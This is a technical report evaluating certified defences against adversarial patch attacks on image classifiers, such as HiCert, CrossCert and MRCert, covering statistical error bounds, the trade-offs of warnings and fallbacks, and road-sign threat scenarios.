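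Uncertified scenes may be easy to find. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the certification function, which the car cannot do, because the attacker knows what the sign shows. If the available scenes resemble ImageNet photographs, about one in 16 is uncertified under HiCert at τ = 0.8 and about one in three under one-mask agreement. At the 0.16 seconds per image that Zhou and colleagues measured, checking 16 photographs takes less than three seconds. At τ = 0.9, about one in 40 is uncertified, and checking 40 photographs takes less than seven seconds. A higher certified ratio leaves fewer uncertified scenes for the attacker to use, but it does not protect those that remain.

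An attacker without the model could still make a good guess by looking for scenes like the combination lock, which differs from a padlock only in its dial, or the flagpole beside a church.

At a checkpoint, a smuggler chooses what to carry and how to pack it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a painted revolver that the classifier classifies as a tin-opener. They report finding an ImageNet photograph of a revolver on which older detectors are vulnerable to this kind of attack. The average over 50,000 photographs offers little reassurance if the smuggler needs only that one.

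Suppose again that 1% of inputs are attacked, but that all the attacked inputs are now uncertified and the mix of unattacked inputs is unchanged. The upper bound on the share of silent outputs that are wrong then rises from 2.7% to 4.7% for HiCert at τ = 0.8, and from 9.1% to 9.9% for one-mask agreement. With either detector, all 100 attacks in 10,000 inputs could succeed, so HiCert's remaining advantage comes from flagging more mistakes on unattacked inputs.

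Even an attacker who strikes at random can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is at most 1 − r^k. For ten attempts, the bound is 47% with HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 97% with one-mask agreement. Failed attempts may trigger warnings, which are more likely to expose the attacker at a checkpoint than on an empty road.

A sticker on a road sign also stays there, so if it deceives one car, it may deceive most of the cars that pass. A few stickers on busy roads can therefore account for most of the attacked photographs. The developer's average gives each sign in the test set about equal weight, but more cars pass some signs than others.

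Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they show where successful attacks may and may not lie. They recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. Their paper mainly concerns small changes to the whole input, but the advice also makes sense for patches. Publishing the certified ratio gives an attacker little help, but publishing a list of uncertified road signs shows which ones to target. Secrecy is weak protection, though, because it fails once someone copies the model.

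A developer can also report the certified ratio for each class, which would show whether stop signs, for example, are unusually exposed. But the car can't judge its risk from the ratio for the label it receives. A "100" that comes without a warning may have been a 50 or an 80 before the attack, so the risk depends on how many signs of other classes are uncertified and how easily a patch turns them into a 100.

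### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The ordinary mistakes dominate the bound when attacks are rare, and they are the subject of an older field. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, where the classifier may decline to answer. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

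Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). If g(x) = 1, it returns the label f(x), and if g(x) = 0, it returns "don't know". Two quantities describe its performance:

- **Coverage** = E[g(x)], the share of inputs that it answers.
- **Selective risk** = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)], where y is the true label and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This is the share of its answers that are wrong.

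A guarded classifier fits this definition if g(x) = 1 whenever there is no warning. Its coverage is then the share of inputs that produce silent outputs, and its selective risk on benign inputs is 1 minus its silent accuracy.

Researchers in certified detection use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of images with a certificate. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they do in the ImageNet figures.

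| Detector | Certified ratio | Coverage in selective classification | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 99.2% | 17.3% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 75.9% | 8.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 93.8% | 43.5% | 2.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 97.5% | 13.9% | 1.4% |

A claim of "94% coverage" could therefore describe a detector that answers fewer than half of its inputs.

One way to decide how often a classifier should answer is to use a cost-based model, in which the developer assigns a cost to each error and each refusal and minimises the total. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that such costs would be hard to set for disengaging an autopilot. Another way is to use what *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model, in which the developer sets a maximum selective risk and the classifier answers as many inputs as possible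 without exceeding it.

The simplest selective classifier answers only when its confidence in the whole image is high enough, which takes a single run of the classifier. Zhou and colleagues do not compare HiCert with this rule on the same classifier, so their results don't show whether checking 36 masked copies catches ordinary mistakes better than a confidence threshold does. A threshold gives no guarantee against patches, however, because a patch can make the classifier confidently wrong.

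### Statistical bounds on the errors

If a developer adjusts the threshold until the error rate on a test set is acceptable, the threshold may suit that test set by luck, and the error rate on new inputs may still be too high. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with an exact binomial bound. Suppose the classifier answers k test inputs and gets j of them wrong. The upper limit on its true error rate is the rate b at which the probability of j or fewer errors in k answers equals a small, preset value δ′. For j = 0, b solves (1 − b)^k = δ′.

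The algorithm sorts the test inputs by confidence and uses binary search to find a threshold that answers many inputs while keeping the upper limit within the target. Because the search tries several thresholds, the algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure among them.

One experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 6.5%. It used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the bound would fail. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. On ImageNet, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of images, though an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five.

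The same bound applies to the HiCert figures. If the 50,000 ImageNet photographs were a random sample of live inputs, we could say with 99.9% confidence that at most about 6.5% of live inputs would be uncertified at τ = 0.8. The measured share was 6.2%. For the error rate of silent outputs, the limit would be about 2.9% instead of 2.5%. With only 200 photographs, 12 of them uncertified, the limit on the uncertified share would be about 13%.

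Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of data. To show with 99.9% confidence that at most one silent output in 10,000 is wrong, a developer would need about 69,000 silent outputs in a row without a mistake. At the rate HiCert produces silent outputs on ImageNet, this would take about 160,000 labelled photographs. HiCert made roughly 550 mistakes in fewer than 22,000 silent outputs, which is far more than one in 10,000.

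In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested how well such bounds work for detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, for detectors of AI-generated images, and on artificial data. (This is not the Zhou who led the work on HiCert.)

In trials with 200 artificial test points and an error limit of 5%, thresholds chosen by the measured error rate alone, without the bound, broke the limit on new data 49% to 73% of the time. The exact bound never broke its limit in these trials, but it often allowed no answers at all.

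The choice of bound also affects how many answers are needed. For a limit of 10%, 200 test points and an overall failure chance of 10%, the exact bound requires at least 73 answers with no errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, requires 380, so it can't approve even a perfect detector on 200 points.

### When some groups are harder than others

All these bounds assume that live inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. To check what happens otherwise, Zhou and Wang generated six artificial groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the detector's score predicted them.

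When the calibration data, used to set the threshold, and the test data both contained a mix of all six groups, the exact bound kept to its 10% error limit in all 100 trials and answered 64% of inputs on average. When the calibration data came from three groups and the test data from the other three, the bound broke the limit in 27 of 100 trials, although it should have done so in at most 10. It still answered 62% of inputs.

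They then calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. The limit now failed in only one trial, but coverage, the share of inputs answered, fell from 0.62 to 0.02. Part of the drop came from having only 200 calibration points per group, which was too little evidence to approve more than a few inputs. The hardest group's threshold then applied to every group. Even this threshold had no guarantee for groups absent from the calibration data.

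Real data behaved similarly, because a few hard groups caused most of the failures. In one experiment, the detector had to avoid accepting AI-generated images as real. At a threshold meant to keep errors to 20% overall, it accepted almost no fakes from the generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but fakes made up 23% to 30% of the accepted images for Midjourney and VQDM. Errors exceeded the limit every time the test data included all three of the hardest generators and the calibration data included none, but never when the test data included at most one of the three.

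Zhou and Wang conclude that a bound calibrated on a mixture of groups holds only on average over that mixture. The same is true of the certified ratio. Snow, night driving or a different country's signs may change the share of uncertified images without any attack. An attacker who chooses uncertified scenes shifts the mixture as far as possible.

A shift in the data changes how many live images would qualify for a certificate, but every image that does qualify still has the full guarantee. A developer can therefore report the lowest certified ratio found in any group without changing the detector or adding false alarms. Raising τ until the worst group reaches a target would add some false alarms, as the strictest threshold did in the audit.

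*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a slow certificate against small changes to the whole input with a fast test whose guarantee holds only on average. The test may approve an input whose label an attacker has changed, but on average over random clean inputs this happens at most 5% of the time.

This limit has the same form as 1 minus the certified ratio. It assumes the worst attack on each input but averages over the inputs, and it measures failures as a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. In one ImageNet experiment, the test approved only 29% of images. If it approved as many under attack, the 5% limit alone would allow about one approval in six to be wrong, although the measured failure rate was only 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the limit holds only if the attacker does not control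 which clean inputs arrive, and that the failure rate can exceed the limit in rare classes.

### Conditions for relying on silence

A downstream task can use these bounds only under the following conditions:

- The patch is within the limit. A patch 32 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 corresponds to a sticker about 9 cm wide on a 60 cm sign that fills the photograph. A 15 cm sticker is outside the guarantee, and so are two small ones unless the developer chose the masks with two patches in mind.
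- The test images resemble the live ones, in the conditions under which the camera takes them as well as in what they show. The classifier must also be the one that the developer tested, because retraining it can change which images are certified.
- Attacks are no more likely to hit uncertified images than certified ones. If they are, the developer needs to know what share of the attacked images is uncertified, or else assume that it could be all of them.
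- The developer has a credible upper limit on how many inputs are attacked. Without one, the certified ratio limits how many attacks succeed but not how many silent outputs are wrong.
- The classifier is accurate enough on benign inputs. When 1% of ImageNet inputs are attacked at random, stopping every attack would remove at most 6 of HiCert's 115 wrong silent outputs.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a classifier that always returns the same label. No attack can change its answer, so the kind of certificate they discuss would cover every input, although most of the labels would be wrong. HiCert's definition of certified detection is stricter because it uses the true label. If a classifier labeled every road sign a 50, one-mask agreement would certify only the signs that really are 50s. But the classifier would also give every masked copy the same label, so the detector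 would never warn, and the absence of a warning would be no evidence that a sign is a 50.

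## Certificates that cover the output itself

A HiCert certificate has two weaknesses. A sticker on a certified sign can still trigger a warning, which leaves the car without the right label. And when there is no warning, the car has no way to check whether the sign ahead is certified.

Two other guarantees each remove one of these weaknesses. CrossCert can show before deployment that no allowed patch on a given image will change its label or trigger a warning. MRCert can issue a certificate on the road, for the photograph the camera has just taken. Both build on methods that recover the right label from a patched image.

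### Certified recovery

Write h(x̂) for the label that a recovery method returns for an input x̂. The method certifies a benign image x for recovery if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in A(x).

Certified detection allows the label to change as long as a warning follows, whereas certified recovery does not let it change at all.

PatchCleanser does this by masking twice. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker in the centre of the 50 sign, and the classifier reads the whole photograph and eight of its nine masked copies as 100. It still reads copy 5 as 50, because that copy's mask hides the sticker. PatchCleanser takes each copy whose reading disagrees with the majority and tries every mask in the set on it as a second mask, one at a time. If the classifier reads copy 5 as 50 every time, PatchCleanser returns 50.

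The attacker might try to change the output by making the classifier read copy 1 as 80. But one of the second masks on copy 1 is mask 5, which hides the sticker. If the classifier reads the clean sign as 50 under every pair of masks, it also reads this twice-masked copy as 50. The second masks on copy 1 therefore don't all produce the label 80, and PatchCleanser rejects copy 1. This is why PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the same label to all its copies with one or two masks.

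Other recovery methods run the classifier on many small pieces of the image and return the label with the most votes. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, it can move at most Δ votes from the leading label to another label, which shrinks the lead by at most 2Δ. A lead of more than 2Δ is therefore safe. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five pieces that are all classified as "panda" and a patch that can touch two of them. Even if the patch changes both votes, "panda" still wins by three votes to two.

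*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for 2% patches with one round of masking, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The method places masks so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the masked copies get different labels and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

However, CertMask's proofs cover only the placement of the masks, not whether the voting rule returns the right label, and in the worst case it does not. With k = 6, an attacker who controls all the copies that show the patch could let one of them keep the true label. That label then appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns the attacker's majority label. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with a proven figure.

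### Two recovery methods that check each other

Recovery methods usually give no warnings, so if an image has no recovery certificate, an attacker may be able to change its label without the user seeing anything unusual. Adding an ordinary detector does not help. Zhou and colleagues point out that a detector based on agreement warns whenever the masked copies disagree, and that PatchCleanser needs such a disagreement to correct an attack. The detector would therefore warn about nearly every label that PatchCleanser had corrected.

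CrossCert instead runs two different recovery methods, a slightly revised PatchCleanser and a voting method, and returns PatchCleanser's label. It warns in two situations:

- The two methods return different labels.
- No copy passes PatchCleanser's second round of masking, so that PatchCleanser has to guess by majority.

Zhou and colleagues call a benign image certifiably unwavering if

h(x′) = h(x) and w(x′) = False for every x′ in A(x).

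CrossCert gives this certificate when both methods certify the image for recovery and return the same label. No allowed patch can then change either label, so they always agree. The revision to PatchCleanser rules out the other kind of warning. The original applies the second round only to copies that disagree with the majority, so it can miss the clean copy if an attacker makes that copy part of the majority. The revised version applies the second round to every copy, so it always finds the clean one if the image has a recovery certificate.

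A detection certificate needs only one method to resist the attack. Suppose the voting method has certified the sign as a 50 and PatchCleanser also classifies the clean sign as a 50. If a sticker makes PatchCleanser return 100, the voting method still returns 50, and the disagreement triggers a warning.

CrossCert can certify detection when an attacker can fool both methods, as long as the attacker cannot make them return the same wrong label. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might get from each method without a warning from PatchCleanser. If a sticker in the top left corner could make PatchCleanser return only label 100 and the voting method only label 80, that position is safe. CrossCert certifies detection for the image if the two lists share no label at any position. On ImageNet with 1% patches, this analysis raises the certified accuracy for detection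 from 65.2% to 67.8%.

### How many images are unwavering

Zhou and colleagues tested CrossCert with a vision transformer. The highest shares of images with unwavering certification were 44.68% on ImageNet, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 and 78.75% on CIFAR-10, all for the smallest patch. The table also gives the certified accuracy for detection, including results for PatchCensor and ViP, which Zhou and colleagues reran for the same paper. All the figures count only correctly labelled images.

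| Dataset and patch size | CrossCert, unwavering | CrossCert, detection | PatchCensor, detection | ViP, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 44.7% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 39.5% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 35.5% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
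| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 67.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 94.7% |

In detection, CrossCert scores close to PatchCensor and below ViP, which has the advantage of a masked autoencoder. PatchCensor and ViP have the same scores for 1% and 2% patches on ImageNet because their masks are made of whole tiles and are the same for both sizes.

The unwavering share matters because anyone with a sticker can otherwise force the pipeline to use its fallback. PatchCensor and HiCert don't guarantee against this for any image. With CrossCert, about two thirds of the ImageNet images with a detection certificate for 1% patches are also unwavering, so an attacker cannot use such a patch to send them to a human reviewer. These images also reach the downstream task when there is no attack, since A(x) includes x. The CrossCert paper gives no false alarm rate for the other images.

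Warning more often can raise a detector's certified ratio, but it lowers the unwavering share. If the revised PatchCleanser were used alone and warned only when it had to guess, it would be unwavering on every image it certifies for recovery, which is 61.9% of ImageNet for 1% patches. Adding the voting method cuts this share to 44.7% and raises certified detection from at least 61.9% to 67.8%. Some users may not want to lose the guarantee of no warning on about 17% of images in order to guarantee detection on at most another 6%.

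The weaker of the two methods also limits the result. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% patches, PatchCleanser certifies 66.9% of images for recovery, but only 14.3% are unwavering. Zhou and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings explain the low figure.

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet images took about 41 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, or about three seconds per image. PatchCleanser accounted for 83.3% of that time and the cross-checking for 0.2%. HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image, though on different hardware.

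When a car receives a label from CrossCert without a warning, it cannot determine whether the original image was unwavering. As with HiCert, it can use only averages, and CrossCert certifies a smaller share of images.

### A certificate for the live photograph

Certified recovery, unlike detection, can provide a certificate that applies to an input whose history nobody knows. The MRCert paper credits this reasoning to Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*.

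Let x̂ be the photograph from the camera, and let x be the photograph that the camera would have taken without any patch. The two differ at most inside one allowed region. An attacker who started from x̂ could therefore reach x by filling that region with the original pixels, so x is in A(x̂). Now suppose that a recovery method certifies x̂ itself:

h(x̂′) = h(x̂) for every x̂′ in A(x̂).

Since x is one of these images, h(x̂) = h(x). The car therefore gets the label that the method would have given the unpatched sign, without needing the true label or having to detect whether there is a patch.

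Yatsura and colleagues apply certified recovery to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a scene. They make several copies of the image, hide different parts of each, fill the gaps with an image-completion model, and label each pixel by a vote across the copies. They certify a pixel if its label is the same in every copy and there are at least 2T + 1 copies, where T is the largest number of copies that a patch can affect. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, they certify 46% of pixels for recovery against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

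A voting method can certify an image even after an attack has changed some of its votes, provided the clean image had a lead of more than 4Δ, where Δ is the number of pieces a patch can touch. Suppose nine pieces of a clean sign all vote 50 and a patch can touch two. After an attack, the vote is at worst seven to two. The lead of five is still larger than 2Δ = 4, so the patched sign gets a certificate for the right label.

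Voting on small pieces of an image makes the classifier less accurate. The voting method in the MRCert experiments labels 71.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, about ten percentage points lower than the masking methods.

### Why ordinary masking fails on a patched input

To use PatchCleanser's certificate in deployment, a developer has to replace the true label with f(x̂), the classifier's label for the whole image x̂. The method then certifies x̂ if every copy with one or two masks also has the label f(x̂). Zhou and colleagues prove that if an image x is certified and a patch changes its label, so that the patched version x′ has f(x′) ≠ f(x), the method never certifies x′.

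1. Some mask M hides the patch, so x′_M = x_M.
2. Because x is certified, f(x_M) = f(x). Hence f(x′_M) = f(x).
3. The patch has changed the label of the whole image, so f(x′_M) ≠ f(x′).
4. The certificate for x′ requires every masked copy to have the label f(x′). The copy x′_M does not, so x′ gets no certificate.

In the speed-limit sign example, the classifier labels copy 5 as 50 and the whole photograph as 100. PatchCleanser uses this disagreement to recover the label, but the same disagreement rules out a certificate for the output.

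The proof assumes that x was certified. If it was not, a patched version x′ may pass the test, which is worse than failing it, because all the copies then agree with f(x′) and the method certifies the attacker's label. So if the classifier labels the original correctly, this kind of certificate is never useful on an image whose label the attacker has changed.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the number of masks has to depend on how many patches the input seems to contain. A certificate for a photograph that already has one patch must cover a further patch, so the method must handle two. Adding masks to every test doesn't solve the problem, because if the method tests every input as though it had two patches, the same argument shows that it cannot certify an input that really has one.

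### How MRCert works

MRCert runs a sequence of tests and stops at the first one that the input passes. "Further masks" may repeat a mask that is already in place.

| Test, in order | Label returned | Condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy with one or two masks has the same label as the whole image. | the label of the whole image | The same holds for every copy with up to three masks. |
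| Some one-mask copy keeps its label under any two further masks. | the label of that copy | Some one-mask copy keeps its label under any three further masks. |
| Some two-mask copy keeps its label under any two further masks. | the label of that copy | no certificate |
| None of these holds. | the label of the whole image | no certificate |

An untouched photograph should pass on the first line of the table. A photograph with one successful patch should fail on the first line and pass on the second, and one with two patches should pass on the third.

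For the 50 sign with a sticker in the centre, the classifier labels the whole photograph as 100 and copy 5 as 50, so the top test fails. MRCert returns 50 if the classifier still labels copy 5 as 50 whichever two further masks are applied. If the label stays 50 whichever three are applied, MRCert also issues a certificate.

To see why the certificate is sound, let K be the mask on copy 5 and add any further patch to the photograph. Some mask L hides the new patch, so a copy with both K and L looks the same as it did before the patch was added. That copy is still read as 50, even under any two further masks. The new photograph therefore passes one of the first three tests.

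No label other than 50 can pass any of the tests. The top test includes the copy masked with K and L, which is labeled 50. The next two tests require a rival copy to keep its label when K and L are the further masks, but with those masks the copy is labeled 50. So MRCert returns 50 whatever the new patch is. The new patch could restore the original pixels under the sticker, so MRCert also returns 50 for the unpatched sign.

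Before deployment, a developer can check which benign images will keep their certificates under attack. If the classifier gives the same label to the unmasked image and to every copy with up to four masks, every patched version of the image gets that label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified.

This requirement is severe. In the example with nine masks, each 96 pixels wide, four masks can cover the corners of the photograph and leave visible only a cross with arms 32 pixels wide, about a quarter of the image.

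### MRCert under attack

Zhou and colleagues used the base classifier's gradients to attack 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16-pixel patches, and kept the most damaging patched version of each. The classifier labeled only 14.6% of these correctly. The researchers compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient method related to PatchCleanser, on the same classifier.

| Result on the attacked photographs | MRCert | PatchCURE |
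|---|---|---|
| Right label | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| Right label and a certificate | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| The same, among photographs that the classifier misread | 35.1% | 0.0% |

The last row gives what the paper calls adversarial certified accuracy. The classifier misclassified 427 of the 500 photographs, and MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for about 150 of them. PatchCURE recovered slightly more labels overall, but on the misclassified photographs it could not show which of its labels were reliable.

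With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier misclassified every photograph, and MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy fell to 24.8%. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, this accuracy was 88.1% for the smaller patch and 80.2% for the larger one. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but MRCert reached only 41.5% and 46.6% there, so the small number of classes does not explain the high accuracy on ImageNette.

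The experiment tests MRCert against one attack, whereas the round-trip share holds for any single patch within the limit. The next table gives this share for clean ImageNet photographs. In the table, "voting" means the voting half of CrossCert.

| Method and patch width | Right label | Right label and a certificate | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
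| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| Voting, 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| Voting, 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

The 38.7% is consistent with the lower figure of 35.1% under attack. The 38.7% is a share of all clean photographs, while the 35.1% leaves out photographs on which the attack failed, and those are often the easiest to certify.

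The round-trip share shrinks quickly as the patch grows. MRCert's round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for resisting two patches, and PatchCURE could not certify any photograph against two 48-by-48-pixel patches. At that size, a successful attacker should therefore be able to remove MRCert's certificate from any photograph.

Certifying all 50,000 photographs took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. If a live photograph took as long, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 34 metres before certification finished.

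### When the original label was wrong

A live certificate shows that the label is the one MRCert would give the unpatched original, but not that this label is right. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that the classifier labels the original correctly, and they warn that if it doesn't, an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. They consider this particularly a problem for voting methods, which mislabel more clean images, but MRCert also mislabels 18.7% of clean ImageNet photographs.

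MRCert can certify a wrong label even when the classifier labels the whole photograph correctly. Suppose a photograph shows a flagpole beside a church, and the classifier labels it "flagpole" but switches to "church" when a mask hides the flag. If the classifier still labels the masked copy "church" under any three further masks, MRCert overrules "flagpole" and certifies "church". The proof and the certificate are both valid, because no patch would change the answer. This probably happens rarely, since MRCert's clean accuracy is only 0.3 points below PatchCURE's for the smaller patch.

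The published measures count only correct certified labels. They do not include the number of wrong labels that receive a certificate, which would be the most important figure for a car that acts on certificates.

### What each guarantee allows

The next table compares HiCert at τ = 0.8, CrossCert and MRCert on ImageNet with patches of about 2%. The three systems use different classifiers, so small differences in their results mean little. The two figures of 39.5% match by coincidence.

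| | Silence from HiCert | Unwavering certificate from CrossCert | Live certificate from MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee applies to | a benign test image | a benign test image | the live photograph |
| What the downstream task may assume | A wrong label got through only if the original was uncertified. | If the original was unwavering, no patch could change its label or trigger a warning. | The label is the one that the unpatched original would get. |
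| Clean images with a right label and the guarantee | 82.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Images whose right label is sure to remain usable under attack | none | 39.5% | 15.6% |

In the last row, "usable" means without a warning for HiCert and CrossCert, and with a certificate for MRCert.

Of the three certificates, only the live one gives the car information about the photograph it is processing. Its value also depends less on how common attacks are. If an attacker patches every input, all of HiCert's silent outputs may be wrong. MRCert would still correctly label and certify at least 15.6% of inputs. It can certify a wrong label only if it also mislabels the original image, which limits certified wrong labels to at most 18.7% of inputs. These limits alone would allow just over half of the certified labels to be wrong, but the real share is probably much lower, because few mislabeled images keep the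 same wrong label under so many masks.

Neither certificate solves the problem of two photographs that differ by one patch and have different correct labels. If a system labels both correctly, the patch changes its output, so neither photograph can be unwavering or receive a live certificate.

A car that acted only when MRCert issued a certificate would use correct labels for 39.5% of clean photographs, about as many as the 42.4% for a car that acted whenever HiCert gave no warning. Both cars would send more than 40% of clean photographs to the fallback.

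## What happens after a warning

HiCert at τ = 0.8 warns on 56.6% of all benign ImageNet photographs, including those the classifier gets wrong. The fallback therefore handles more inputs than the classifier, even without an attack.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some always give an answer, but usually a worse one, such as a simpler model, a hand-written rule or a constant. Others protect the quality of the answer at the price of delay, money or refusals, as when a vehicle stops or a person takes over. Let a be the share of inputs that go to the fallback, u the average usefulness of an answer, and c the average cost of producing one. Then

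u_total = (1 − a) u_model + a u_fallback,

c_total = c_model + a c_fallback.

The model's cost appears in full because the model runs on every input before the fallback does.

The images that trigger HiCert's warnings are harder than average, so the first formula needs care here. At τ = 0.8, 56.6% of images trigger a warning, and the classifier still labels 71% of those correctly (40.1% of all images). Unless a simpler model beats 71% on these same images, the system would do better on benign inputs by ignoring the warning. At τ = 0.9, the simpler model would have to beat 80%.

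### Stops, reviewers and second factors

Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe stop for driving, human review for content moderation, and an additional verification factor for face or voice recognition. They accept false refusals as a trade-off that each fallback can handle. When about half of all correctly read inputs trigger a warning, that claim is more plausible for some fallbacks than for others.

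At τ = 0.8, HiCert gives false alarms on 44.5% of correctly read road signs. A car that stopped at every warning would stop at nearly half of those signs, and other drivers would not expect it to. Handing control to the driver instead is safer only if the driver is paying attention, and a driver who has to read half the signs gets little help from the system.

A simple rule could handle warnings better, but the choice of rule matters. If the car keeps its current speed after a warning, a false alarm on a 30 sign takes it through a school zone at 50. If it slows to 30 after every warning, false alarms only delay the car and annoy the drivers behind it.

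The car also has little time to decide. Zhang and colleagues put the limit at tens of milliseconds for driving and hundreds for moderation and authentication. On hardware like that used in the HiCert experiments, only the set of four large masks would be fast enough for a car.

In moderation, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes seconds or longer to make a classification that a model makes in milliseconds. Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, a review takes five seconds, and warnings are as common as on ImageNet. Reviewing every image would take about 174 eight-hour shifts a day. One-mask agreement would reduce this to 42 shifts, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 would reduce it to 98. The platform could cover 98 shifts if it hired enough reviewers, but HiCert would then save less than half of the review work.

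Access control is the easiest case. If a face reading triggers a warning, the gate can require a card or a code, which takes the visitor a few seconds. Visitors do the extra work themselves, so this fallback can handle a crowd better than a fixed team of reviewers. But if the gate refuses entry after a warning, as in one of Lorenz and colleagues' examples, it could lock out half of the people it had recognised correctly. A code also doesn't help at a weapons checkpoint, because a guard still has to open the bag.

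### What a silent error has to cost

Zhou and colleagues recommend a threshold such as 0.8 for safety-critical uses, but they do not assign a cost to a warning. The calculation below is this report's own and combines their ImageNet shares with assumed costs.

Let F be the cost of one use of the fallback and E the cost of one silent error, meaning a wrong label that reaches the downstream task without a warning. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing and that the fallback always settles the matter. If a detector produces W warnings and S silent errors per hundred benign inputs, the total cost is

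W × F + S × E.

Switching from one-mask agreement to HiCert at τ = 0.8 raises warnings from 24.1 to 56.6 and cuts silent errors from 6.6 to 1.1. This sends 32.5 more inputs to the fallback and removes 5.5 silent errors, so the switch is worthwhile if E is more than about six times F (32.5/5.5).

This compares only two detectors. The next table takes the same change in smaller steps, starting from a classifier with no detector.

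| Change in the detector | Extra warnings per 100 inputs | Silent errors removed | The change pays if E/F exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none to one-mask agreement | 24.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| one-mask agreement to τ = 0.5 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| τ = 0.5 to 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| τ = 0.6 to 0.7 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| τ = 0.7 to 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 14 |
| τ = 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.5 | 0.9 | 33 |

If a silent error is six times as bad as a fallback, HiCert at τ = 0.6 is a better choice than τ = 0.8. Its loss is about 56 times F per hundred inputs, compared with about 63 or 64 times F for both HiCert at τ = 0.8 and one-mask agreement. The threshold of 0.8 has the lowest loss of those in the table only if a silent error is between 14 and 33 times as bad as a fallback.

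The ratio of 33 is sensitive to rounding because its denominator is the difference between two small percentages. Given the published shares of 1.1% and 0.2%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 29 to 37. The false silent ratios, which Zhou and colleagues also report, give a ratio of about 35.

A single value of E is also a simplification, since some silent errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog on ImageNet, do almost no harm. F may rise with the load, because the hundredth bag in a queue waits longer than the first.

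### How attacks change the sum

Certificates gain value in this calculation when images are attacked. Suppose attacks fall on images at random, succeed without a warning on every uncertified image, and trigger a warning on every certified one. Changing from one-mask agreement to HiCert at τ = 0.8 raises the certified ratio by 24.5 percentage points, so it turns an average of 24.5 silent errors into warnings for every hundred attacked images. The change is worthwhile if E exceeds F.

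The table mixes attacked and benign inputs.

| Share of inputs attacked | One-mask agreement to τ = 0.8 pays if E/F exceeds | τ = 0.8 to 0.9 pays if E/F exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.9 | 33 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 32 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 23 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 7.2 |

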